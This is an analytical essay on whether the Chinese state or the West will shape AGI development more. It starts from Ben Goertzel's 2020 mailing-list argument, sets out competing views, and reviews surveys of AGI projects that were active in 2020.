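# Whether the Chinese state or the West will have more influence over AGI development

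## The 2020 claim and what it asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people can. Companies in the United States and China now name it as their goal, and people who follow the field disagree about which side will do more to shape it. On 31 December 2020, Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, briefly made the case for the West in a message to the AGI mailing list. He wrote that he saw no evidence that China would have more influence on AGI than the West. He said China did not yet have a counterpart to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, or to OpenAI in San Francisco, or even small projects like his own.

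Goertzel had a stake in the answer, because two of his four Western examples of what China lacked were his own projects. His CV of May 2021 lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services and AGI research, and chairman of the OpenCog Foundation, which coordinates work on an open-source AGI system (Goertzel, 2021). But he also knew China at first hand. He had lived in Hong Kong for nine years, the AGI conference series he founded had met in Beijing and Shenzhen, and his CV records a Chinese state science grant for robot-learning research at Xiamen University from 2009 to 2012.

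### The exchange on the mailing list

Steve Richfield started the thread, "CCP as a model for AGI", on 29 December. He proposed that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which he described as about 500 people working together to manage a country, was itself a fair model of an AGI, and he asked why anyone would expect an AGI to be friendlier. Goertzel's reply on 30 December turned to who would build a machine AGI. He predicted that it would emerge first from organisations centred in the West, and that Chinese institutions would then try to copy it but be too slow to catch up.

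James Bowery, one of the organisers of the Hutter Prize, which rewards better text compression as a way of encouraging AI research, thought this missed the point. He was willing to grant that the United States might be better at producing an AGI in silicon. What mattered to him was which side could bend the other to its own goals. He called this "Turking", after the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine that had a human player inside: one system uses another's people as its working parts. If the CCP could assimilate the United States to its utility function more easily than the reverse, Bowery argued, it no longer mattered which country was the more intelligent system. (A utility function is a rule that scores every outcome by how much an agent wants it.)

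In his reply, Goertzel wrote that large nations are not "one-dimensional utility-maximizers". He said they have many vague objectives whose weights keep shifting, and that much of what they do serves no goal. He therefore thought that asking whose utility function would win was probably the wrong framing. He did think it made sense to ask who would have more influence on AGI, and on that question he wrote that "the AGI advantage seems clearly to US/UK". He closed by inviting better arguments for the other side.

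A participant posting as Nanograte Knowledge Technologies argued that China had no need to develop its own AGI if it could wait and take somebody else's for free. The same poster also expected China to unveil its own general AI technologies before long. Goertzel replied on 1 January that he had met the AGI-oriented teams at Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and leading AI professors at Tsinghua, Fudan and Peking universities, and that the pattern of hiring in China did not fit a large secret project. Later that day he wrote that he had looked "moderately hard" for signs of an AGI drive and had not found any. He thought this was partly because AGI frightened Beijing.

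### The argument and its hedges

Written out as premises and a conclusion, Goertzel's argument is this:

1. The organisations that set out to build AGI are the ones that shape it.
2. The West has such organisations, large and small, and China has none to match them.
3. So there is at present no evidence that China will influence AGI more than the West will.

Goertzel never stated premise 1, but his argument depends on it, because without it a list of missing laboratories has no bearing on influence. The premise is plausible insofar as whoever designs and trains a system makes many decisions about how it behaves, and outsiders usually hear of those decisions late. But it looks too strong as a general rule. A chip supplier or a regulator can shape AGI without trying to build it, and a group that does try can have little effect on the systems that end up mattering. Goertzel himself gave "corporate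 shareholders vs. the scientific community" as another pair whose influence one might compare, even though shareholders don't build the systems.

Premise 2 rests on the visits and conversations of one well-connected man, Goertzel. These are decent evidence of what large companies and leading universities were doing openly, but weaker evidence of everything else. Goertzel's claim was that China had no counterpart lab, meaning no organisation with AGI as its stated aim and the staff, money and results to make that aim credible. He cannot have meant that nobody in China was interested in AGI, since he had met AGI-oriented teams inside Chinese companies.

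The conclusion is modest. It concerns the evidence available in December 2020, and Goertzel hedged it with "Things could evolve that way." His forecast from the day before was bolder but had a time limit. He wrote that all of this could change in ten years, so his comments were most relevant if AGI arrived within about seven. Those seven years run to the end of 2027, so the forecast is still open in late 2026. He also granted that China had "tremendous resources" to bring to AGI if it ever turned in that direction.

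### What counts as AGI

Scoring the forecast requires some agreement on what AGI is, and the term has been loose from the start. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article. Goertzel liked it well enough but had reservations about the word "general", since every real system is better at some problems than at others. On that view, generality is a matter of degree, so AGI need not arrive on a particular day.

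Some definitions are stricter. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives AI systems the test batteries that psychologists give to people and scores them from 0 to 100%. The systems of 2025 fell short of that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, describes their abilities as jagged, with very strong performance on tasks that depend on knowledge and serious deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. It also finds that the 2025 definition does not settle whether an AGI must be able to act on its own or only perform well on request.

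The matter became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel chaired as of his 2021 CV, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The evidence it surveys includes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind the benchmark warns against treating even a saturated score as proof of AGI.

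If Huang and Brockman are right, a Western organisation has built AGI first, and the first half of Goertzel's forecast has come true a year before its deadline. Otherwise, that half remains untested. Neither outcome would show who has the most influence, because other AGIs will presumably follow the first, and governments and rivals can act on a system and its makers after it exists.

"The West" here means the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and their close allies, although Goertzel's comparison was mostly with the first two. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most such models today are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text by predicting what comes next. OpenCog and SingularityNET are independent AGI projects, small efforts outside governments and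 large companies. China also has state-founded institutes, which are research bodies that central or local government set up, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

### Where AGI is built, and who has a hold on the builders

Goertzel's message of 31 December shifts between China as a place and China as a government. He begins with whether "China" will exert more influence than the West. A few lines later he is puzzled that anyone expects the Chinese government to assimilate the United States to its goals and so dominate AGI. He replies that China has the larger population and an extraordinary capacity for making electronics, but that the United States and Britain are ahead on AGI. That reply is about where the expertise is, so it doesn't address the worry about the Chinese government.

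China and the West differ in their share of the frontier, meaning the part of the world's most advanced AGI work that each side's organisations do. Counting labs, researchers and leading models gives an estimate of this share. The Chinese state and Western states also differ in what they can make developers do. The most direct form of this influence is state control, meaning how far a government can determine what a developer trains, releases or buys, or whom it hires. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge report on Britain's options, defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity "to develop, control, and govern" the technology according to its own priorities. A nation often has some of these abilities without the others.

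Britain is an example of a country that hosts a leading laboratory but has little control over it. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later, as Reuters' *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025) recounts. A count of laboratories by location would have put Britain near the top of the world throughout the following decade, but DeepMind's American parent company decides who runs it and what it is for. The AI Now Institute quotes the investor Ian Hogarth, who asked in 2018 whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether it could still buy DeepMind back. Britain did not buy it back, and much of what the government now gets from the company comes by agreement. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company agrees to explore a version of its Gemini model for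 government departments and to work with officials on AI for science.

Ownership does not explain everything here either. ThePrint observes that Hassabis kept leading the business from London for years after the sale and also took charge of the parent company's other AI operations, so the American acquisition became, internally, a British takeover. The same article reports a recent shake-up in which Hassabis stepped down and a more conventional arrangement began to take shape. Britain had kept some influence through the people in charge, but it had no guarantee that they would stay.

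The United States is home to the labs and their parent companies, but its government does not have settled control over them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* finds no productive and predictable balance between American AI firms and the state, and cites the falling-out between Anthropic, a leading American lab, and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026.

Goertzel made a similar point in his message of 30 December 2020. He acknowledged that Beijing could get intelligence and military work done directly inside China's big internet companies, whereas Washington had to go through slow contractors and awkward arrangements with the technology industry. He therefore put the West ahead as a place to build AGI, but China ahead in at least one kind of access to the builders. Bowery had conceded that the United States might well be the better place to build. The two men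 agreed more than it seemed, but they still disagreed about whether one state could gain power over the other side's builders, which can't be settled by listing who has which laboratory.

### What a missing laboratory does not tell us

Even as a claim about places, the argument has a gap. The absence of a laboratory in one year is poor evidence about later years, because new AI companies can grow quickly. Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, less than three years after Goertzel's message (Griessel, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). He has since told investors that developing AGI comes before maximising profit, according to a Chinese report of the meeting cited in Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). According to *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic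 and security relations with China, both China and the United States have a number of organisations near the frontier of AI capability. Goertzel's hedge covered this possibility, but the only reason his argument gave for thinking it unlikely over seven years was his low opinion of Chinese institutions' capacity for radical innovation.

The other gap concerns governments, which can influence AGI without a laboratory of their own. They can invest in someone else's lab or copy its work. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in the company's funding round. Such an investment does not amount to control, but it gives the state an interest in a lab it did not found. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a modern technical form of the Nanograte poster's idea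 of waiting and taking.

A government can also influence foreign labs by withholding what they need. The United States has export controls on China that ban, or require a license for, the sale or remote use of advanced chips and chip-making tools. According to Reuters, Liang told his investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint and that the main gap with the United States was in access to resources more than know-how. He has a commercial interest in describing the gap that way. If he is even partly right, the United States is shaping what a Chinese AGI developer can train, though it owns no share of the company and has no authority over its staff. Bowery had this kind of cross-border influence in mind, but he expected it to run mainly from China to the United States.

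A laboratory in China also does not automatically add to the Chinese state's influence. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* holds that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for industry and public services. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that, according to a DeepSeek engineer, the company released some of its software in October 2026 to help AGI arrive sooner. If both accounts are accurate, companies pursuing AGI can increase China's share of frontier AI even though their government does not have that goal. How much influence the state gains then depends on what it can get those companies to do.

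## Three views of who will shape AGI

Writers on this question give broadly three answers. Some, like Goertzel in 2020, expect Western organisations to keep the larger influence over AGI. Others expect the Chinese state to gain it. A third group thinks neither government will decide the matter, because founders, companies, markets and researchers already do. Most of these writers were not replying to one another, and they don't all mean the same thing by influence.

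### The case for the West

Eleven years before the mailing-list exchange, Goertzel thought China might well develop AGI first. He spent four weeks there in the summer of 2009, organising a summer school on AGI at Xiamen University and working with Hugo de Garis, who ran the university's Artificial Brain Lab. De Garis had been telling him that China had great potential for AGI research. In *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), written after the trip, Goertzel said his gut feeling was that de Garis was probably right. He thought the field could advance much faster in China than elsewhere if a moderate number of AGI researchers, Western and Chinese, took up the opportunities there.

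Goertzel gave several reasons. China's economy was still growing during a world recession. Its students worked long hours and had excellent training in advanced mathematics and the theory of algorithms. Highly educated people cost little to employ, so research money from abroad would pay for a lot of work. The central government could quickly move very large resources to a technology it considered important. China had also never had an "AI winter", a period when Western funders lost faith in AI and cut their support. Chinese funders therefore treated AGI like any other advanced technology, whereas the American funding community, he said, had a "chip on its shoulder" about it.

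But he also listed four handicaps. Chinese universities taught narrowly within disciplines, while AGI draws on many. The country had great software engineers but no large, cutting-edge software industry, so it had little experience running complicated projects with "agile" methods, in which a team builds in short cycles and keeps revising its plan. In many workplaces, people did not feel free to offer new ideas or criticise those of more senior colleagues. Restrictions on travel and the internet cut researchers off from colleagues abroad.

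Goertzel thought that foreign AGI experts could help with all four. They would bring experience of interdisciplinary teaching, project management and research groups with little hierarchy. They would also attract other foreign visitors and encourage Chinese students to travel. As outsiders, they could change a Chinese university in ways that a Chinese colleague could not. Goertzel did not think the Chinese lacked good ideas about AGI, but he argued that no country had a monopoly on them, so whichever country built an international research community would probably win.

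Recruiting these people would be hard. Salaries were low by international standards, spouses would struggle to find work, some researchers would fear for their careers, and the political system put some foreigners off. (The Chinese government blocked the site where Goertzel published the essay.) Goertzel still thought that clear offers from Chinese universities, followed by good treatment, could overcome these obstacles. He predicted that if China did not take the lead in AGI, it would be because it failed to attract and keep enough foreign research leaders.

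By December 2020 Goertzel no longer thought that China was in the race to build AGI. He gave several reasons besides the missing laboratories he had listed. He argued that radical innovation suffers where people don't trust each other, and he saw a persistent culture of mistrust in China. He thought that copying and adapting Western inventions would probably not be enough to overtake the West, because conditions in the two places differ too much. He also expected the first organisation to build AGI to be fast and agile, and so hard to catch. Finally, he believed that Beijing did not much want AGI, because it valued stability and preferred a collection of narrow AI systems, each built for a particular job, that it could direct.

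His 2009 list of handicaps included the reluctance to speak up at work, but he thought good managers could solve it, and he had seen Chinese workplaces that were free of it. In 2020 he saw a larger problem, describing Chinese institutions in general as "creativity-phobic". He had also considered the central government an asset in 2009 because it could direct so much money at AGI. In 2020 he cited the government's fear of AGI as one reason China had no DeepMind.

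The argument of *Will China Build AGI First?* depended entirely on foreign experts, but Goertzel's 2020 argument does not mention them. He did not say whether China had tried to recruit them and failed, so it is unclear whether he thought his earlier prediction had come true. By then he knew China much better, and the West had changed as well. In 2009, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI existed, and China's lack of prejudice against AI was an advantage because Western funders were prejudiced against it. That advantage mattered little once Western investors were paying for laboratories whose stated aim was AGI. Goertzel did not give this as a reason for changing his mind, but it is consistent with the importance he gave those two laboratories.

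The case for the West can also be made without Goertzel's claim that China has no comparable laboratories. In *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on the place of science and technology in Chinese state-building, Bequelin (2026) lists the constraints that Chinese developers still face: smaller capital markets, poorer consumers, restricted access to rich Western markets, far less computing capacity than their American rivals, and a limited ability to attract foreign talent. Goertzel considered this last factor decisive in 2009.

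Lin (2026), a former CIA analyst, thinks in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that competition among Chinese AI companies rewards quick deployment and efficiency but leaves long-term basic research underfunded. American universities and national laboratories have historically produced the scientific breakthroughs, and he considers this the most durable American advantage, though one that Washington could squander. On this view, if the next step towards AGI needs a new idea and not just more efficient engineering, it is more likely to come from the United States. Goertzel reached much the same conclusion from a judgement about Chinese culture, but Lin reasons from companies' incentives to fund research, which are easier to check and which a government could change.

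### The case for the Chinese state

The Nanograte poster compared China to Rome to support the idea that Beijing could simply wait for somebody else's AGI. Rome could draw resources from a province without owning it, as long as it had an administrative hold over the local chieftains. Similarly, China could let others do the research and concentrate on becoming the country that everyone depends on for infrastructure, loans and manufactured goods. On this view, Goertzel may have mistaken "ancient prudence" for fear of AGI, since early adopters bear the consequences of everyone else's mistakes.

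If this argument is right, China's lack of AGI laboratories is irrelevant, because a country that planned to absorb somebody else's AGI would have no reason to build its own DeepMind. This also makes the argument hard to test, since a lack of Chinese AGI research supports it as much as a sudden burst would. The poster's evidence was mostly about ports, mines and loans, with very little about AI.

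The argument also depends on latecomers being able to catch up, which Goertzel denied. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the poster some support on this point. It describes AGI as a changing ecosystem that competitors "can and will replicate" and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The analogy has limits, since the Soviet Union did not simply wait but had a large weapons programme of its own. And if copying is easy, the West loses its lead but China does not necessarily gain one, because others can copy too.

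*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a better-documented argument. It starts from the uncertainty about which technical route leads to AGI. Big companies in the United States and Europe have put most of their money into large language models, and research on other approaches has suffered. The study quotes François Chollet, then at Google, who complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". The Chinese state supports language models too, but it also funds alternatives, including systems that imitate the structure of the brain and embodied systems, which learn by acting in an environment, often as robots. If language models stop improving before they reach AGI, Western developers will have little to fall back on, while China will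 already be pursuing several other routes.

Hannas and colleagues take much of their evidence from public statements by senior Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, likens China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes to AGI: models that learn from very large amounts of data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He expects AGI to need a combination of them.

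The CSET team also searched for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese researchers, that discussed general AI together with language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and picked out 24 that addressed the weaknesses of language models. Several of the 24 are attempts to improve language models, for instance by adapting them to new tasks more efficiently. The list is good evidence that Chinese researchers know about these weaknesses, but it does not measure funding for alternatives to language models.

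The CSET team cite solar panels as a precedent. The Chinese government decided at the start of the century to lead that industry, and China now makes at least three quarters of the world's panels. The team think a patient, state-directed effort may likewise do better in AI than companies looking for quick returns, other things being equal. The comparison seems weaker than they suggest, because engineers already knew how to make solar panels and had to learn to make them cheaply and in great numbers, whereas nobody in January 2025 knew how to make an AGI. The study also described language models as having no real mechanism for reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored well on ARC-AGI-3. China's pursuit of several approaches would help it most if language models, the approach favoured in the West, failed, which they have not done so far.

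In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), Matthew Johnson argues that AGI has gone from a distant research aim in 2017 to an explicit goal of Chinese policy. He says the Party wants both useful applications and frontier research, contrary to the common view that it cares only about spreading applications. In his account, each helps the other, because applications bring growth and political legitimacy while frontier research makes the country independent of foreign technology. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets safety and ethics standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

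If this works, Johnson expects it to bind AGI to the Party-state's system of government. Officials would help decide what values the systems have, where people use them and on what terms other countries get them. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains that Chinese developers already have to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter what their models produce. Zhu's research at the Beijing Institute would go deeper, because he wants to build in values that drive a general AI's learning from the start. Hannas and colleagues point out that this would also address the leadership's fear that large models might undermine its rule.

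*Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels 2026) emphasizes Western weakness. Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, surveys the warnings about AI from scientists, the Pope and the heads of technology companies, and sees no institution in the open societies with the authority to act on them. The most he hopes for there is that the companies slow down voluntarily. He contrasts this with China, where the Communist Party is hard to remove and will not let a machine threaten its position. His argument is about who will be able to govern AGI, so it could hold even if American companies built it first. However, he moves rather quickly from the Party's determination to control AI to its ability to do so, and an AGI might be hard to control for reasons unrelated to political will.

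### The case that neither government decides

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a division of labour summed up by an official Chinese slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Yu takes the stage to mean power stations and transmission lines, data centres in China's energy-rich west, support for domestic chipmakers, and schools and universities that train people for AI. National, provincial and city governments provide these and then invite companies to compete, in what Yu calls "managed pluralism".

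Yu's essay only partly supports the claim that governments don't decide, because it gives the state a large part in this. Whoever supplies the electricity and chips has a say in how large a model anyone can train. But planning for AI in this way does not let a government choose which company wins or what its researchers try next. A commentary on interest.co.nz similarly calls the Chinese system a "state-orchestrated platform", in which private companies do most of the innovating. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* also presents the government as an investor, regulator and customer that mostly works with private companies without coercing them.

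Lin gives the market more weight. He argues that it drives China's progress in AI as much as the state does, and that the two often push it in different directions. Chinese commentators call the result involution (*neijuan*), competition so intense that it exhausts everyone who takes part. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and the smaller companies suffered badly. The large companies also spend millions hiring away each other's best researchers.

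By Lin's account, more than thirty provincial-level governments also back their own favourite AI companies, often in ways that conflict with national priorities. In its AI plan, Anhui justifies its spending by citing competition with other regions rather than Beijing's strategy. Beijing's policies helped create this competition, but Lin does not think Beijing can fully control it.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reached a similar conclusion from regulatory filings. Since 2023, companies have had to file public-facing generative AI models with Chinese regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, which run up to November 2025. Private companies account for most of the models in every year. State bodies mostly fill gaps left by private companies. For example, Tongji University's engineers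 filed a model called CivilGPT for civil engineering, and public hospitals and state-controlled banks filed assistants that answer questions.

Five provinces account for over 80 per cent of the development and deployment in the records, and Qian links this to subsidies. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers up to ten times that for large foundation models. These payments presumably inflate the count, since a company can earn one with a minor model. The records also leave out military research and anything a company uses only internally, and they count all versions of DeepSeek's model as one entry. They are therefore better evidence about who makes ordinary AI products in China than about who might build AGI.

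Qian and the CSET team both found that Chinese developers are not all pursuing ever larger language models. Hannas and Chang attribute this to the state keeping its options open, while Qian attributes it to companies looking for something to sell, such as virtual presenters for live shopping channels. If Qian is right, much of the variety in Chinese AI development is unrelated to AGI and would help little if language models reached a limit.

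Founders and researchers also have their own aims. According to *Mandate of AI*, the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working towards AGI. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) records that Liang Wenfeng kept full voting control of DeepSeek even though the Chinese government was among the investors in its 2026 funding round. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast from July 2026, Lily Ottinger recalled Chinese researchers telling her that openness was "in our blood". They had learned from open-source software and wanted to give back. If researchers like these publish their models because they believe in doing so, a decision that affects developers worldwide originates with them rather than a ministry.

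In the same podcast, Irene Zhang described AI in China as largely private, with the state still working out how much to take from it. But the state's treatment of private companies can change. Bequelin describes Chinese business leaders as "outside the system" of officials and Party members, which gives them more autonomy but leaves them dependent on officials for licences and credit. In 2020 the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and its founder Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for five years. The state may tighten control when it is more confident about China's position. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), Beijing put growth and regulatory flexibility first after ChatGPT came out, when it felt that China was behind, but became more confident and promised more laws after DeepSeek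 succeeded. The freedom that Lin and Qian describe could therefore shrink as Chinese companies get closer to AGI.

In the West, the corresponding argument can start from a contrast that Goertzel drew but did not develop, between corporate shareholders and the scientific community. Shareholders pay for the data centres and can press a laboratory to release a product. Scientists supply the ideas, and many publish, change employers or move abroad. A struggle between these two groups could affect the character of an AGI more than the country in which the struggle takes place. Gardels is confident in the Chinese Party, but he makes a similar point about the West when he leaves any decision to slow down to the companies.

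Goertzel also thought an outsider could win. In a message of 1 January 2021, he argued that the Chinese government, the American military and, to a lesser degree, the large Western technology companies would all want an AGI with simple controls, which would slow them down. People who gave their systems more freedom to organise themselves might beat these better-funded rivals. His own projects take this approach, so he had an interest in the idea. The idea is also hard to reconcile with his case for the West the day before, which relied on DeepMind, a laboratory that belongs to one of those large companies.

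### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what "influence" should mean, and no evidence will settle that. The rest comes down to questions of fact:

- **Can Chinese organisations build AGI?** Goertzel's argument of 2020 needs the answer to be no, or at least not soon. Johnson's needs it to be yes. The Nanograte poster's argument works either way.
- **How long does a lead last?** Goertzel expected the first developer of AGI to stay out of reach. If others can reproduce its work within months, coming first matters much less.
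- **Are large language models enough?** Hannas and Chang's argument depends on the West having neglected something that AGI requires.
- **Does Beijing want AGI, and would its wish for control slow the work?** Johnson thinks that AGI is a top priority. Goertzel thought that it frightened the leadership.
- **Could Beijing take over a private company's best model?** In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, four contributors gave odds on what would happen when a Chinese company matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Three of them put the chance that the state would keep the model for itself at between 10 and 20 per cent. The fourth, Zhang, put it at 45 per cent.
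- **How much control do Western governments have over their own developers?** If they have little, a Western lead mainly gives influence to companies and their shareholders.
- **Does China still need foreign experts?** Goertzel thought so in 2009. Yu reports that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, so it may matter more now where those people choose to work.

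## Which organisations were trying to build AGI in 2020

Unlike most points in dispute, Goertzel's list of what China lacked in December 2020 was simply a claim about which organisations existed. That year, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, was counting AGI projects around the world.

### How the institute counted

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the institute's first count and found 45 projects. Most were in the United States, and all the larger ones were there or in allied countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. The wider search also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the number had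 barely grown.

The survey drew its leads from the 2017 list, earlier technical reviews of the field (some by Goertzel), the journal and conference proceedings of AGI researchers, and suggestions from readers. It also used keyword searches on Google, Crunchbase (a directory of companies) and GitHub (a code-sharing site). Goertzel commented on a draft. The survey is therefore not wholly independent of him, and it probably covered the researchers around his conferences better than it covered others.

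A project qualified if it described its work as AGI, or if it was trying to build AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It counted as active if it had made any public update between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. These criteria were broad enough to include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had recently shut down.

The institute assigned each project one lead country, where its administrative or operational leaders worked, and any partner countries, where it had other offices or formal partners. It judged size mainly by full-time staff, from small (about five people or fewer) to large (about 50 or more), and adjusted for funding, publications and results. For companies that also did other kinds of AI research, it counted only the AGI work. These classifications took judgement and could change. In 2017 the institute listed China as the lead country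 of SingularityNET, one of Goertzel's examples of what China lacked. In 2020 it listed the Netherlands.

### What the 2020 survey found

The United States led 32 of the 72 projects, China five and Britain four. China was a partner in four more, and six of its nine projects, including OpenCog and SingularityNET, also operated in the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this overlap as a sign that the two countries were cooperating on AGI more than competing. That seems generous, since the overlap included Baidu's office in California and Tencent's in Seattle, and a company may open a foreign office simply to hire people.

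The only four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation efforts headquartered in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The next two largest, at Microsoft and the start-up Vicarious, were American.

Nine projects had military links, seven of them American and two Chinese. Most of these links were support for basic research, but Cyc, a Texan company, had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. The 2020 survey found no large government project, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of it concludes that there was no sign of any government pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

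Only two projects were wholly inside a government, and both were Chinese. They belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. They were also the only projects with links to the Chinese military, in both cases through the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. One project's link was a single co-written paper.

The table sets the five Chinese-led projects beside the four that Goertzel named, using the ratings that Fitzgerald and colleagues gave them.

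| Project | Lead country | Type | Size in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | China | State research centre | Medium (about 15–30 staff) |
| Baidu Research | China | Company laboratory | Small-medium (about 5–15) |
| Tencent AI Lab | China | Company laboratory | Small-medium |
| China Brain Project | China | State research programme | Small (about 5 or fewer) |
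| He4o | China | One programmer's open-source project | Small |
| DeepMind | Britain | Company laboratory | Large (about 50 or more) |
| OpenAI | United States | Nonprofit with a commercial arm | Large |
| OpenCog | United States | Nonprofit | Medium |
| SingularityNET | Netherlands | Nonprofit with a commercial arm | Medium |

The five Chinese projects in the survey would have had about 70 people in total even if each were at the top of its size band. The largest projects in the survey had more than 100 people each.

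The evidence that the five Chinese organisations were pursuing AGI also varied. Baidu Research had said in 2018 that it was working on AGI, but by 2020 this no longer appeared to be a significant theme there. Tencent's laboratory did not list AGI among its interests, but the surveyors counted it because the company had said that Juewu, a program that beat top players of a popular video game in 2019, would help it towards AGI. The China Brain Project was mainly a neuroscience programme, with a strand of brain-inspired computing, and the surveyors could not find a website for it four years after its announcement. The evidence was strongest for the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence in Beijing, which studied how the brain works in order to build intelligent systems and named human-level AI as the goal.

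Small projects had also disappeared in China and Hong Kong. Real AI, a Hong Kong company on the 2017 list, was no longer publicly active by 2020. De Garis's laboratory at Xiamen had apparently closed about a year after Goertzel's 2009 visit.

### What the survey probably missed

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English, so they must have undercounted Chinese organisations. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which drew on Chinese sources, described some 30 Chinese organisations working towards more general AI. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2018 and aimed to build "strong artificial intelligence", and Horizon Robotics, a Beijing chip company that opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley in 2018 and advertised for researchers to help it build AGI. Neither is among the 72. Searching mainly in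 English can't fully explain Horizon's omission, since its laboratory was in California.

The survey also used only public information. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so Fitzgerald and colleagues thought they might have missed about six more in 2020. Secrecy could hide projects in any country, but it may have hidden more in China, because American academics usually acknowledge military funding in their papers, which makes their military links easy to find.

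Alibaba shows the limits of public information. The survey examined the company closely but left it out because it found only narrow AI. Yet Goertzel had visited Alibaba and met one of the AGI-oriented teams he knew of, which the company's web pages evidently did not reveal. In June 2021, Alibaba's research academy announced a very large model and said it wanted the model to become the world's leading AGI model.

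The third limitation matters most in hindsight, because the leading systems since 2020 have come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said explicitly that they wanted AGI, because there were too many to examine individually and they would have far outnumbered the rest. DeepMind and OpenAI qualified because they had announced that goal. Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, did not, because most of its work was on narrow AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the picture "would look substantially different". The rule excluded both Western and Chinese groups, so its effect on the ratio between them is hard to judge. But it favoured organisations that talked about AGI, and if Chinese companies had less to gain from the label in 2020, it excluded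 more of them.

The 2020 list also exaggerated the West's lead in numbers. Crunchbase and GitHub supplied 25 of its 39 new projects, and many of those 25 were tiny. The count gave a hobbyist's web page the same weight as OpenAI. The ratio of 32 American projects to five Chinese ones is therefore a poor measure of each country's share of the frontier, and the projects' sizes are more informative.

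### The evidence in Chinese

Hannas and colleagues chose their 30 or so organisations for their professional standing, achievements, published research and declared aims, as reported in Chinese sources they judged reliable. They sorted them into three groups: ten working on mainstream computational AI, ten drawing on brain science, and a third group working on brain-computer interfaces and chips modelled on the brain. All twenty in the first two groups existed by the end of 2020.

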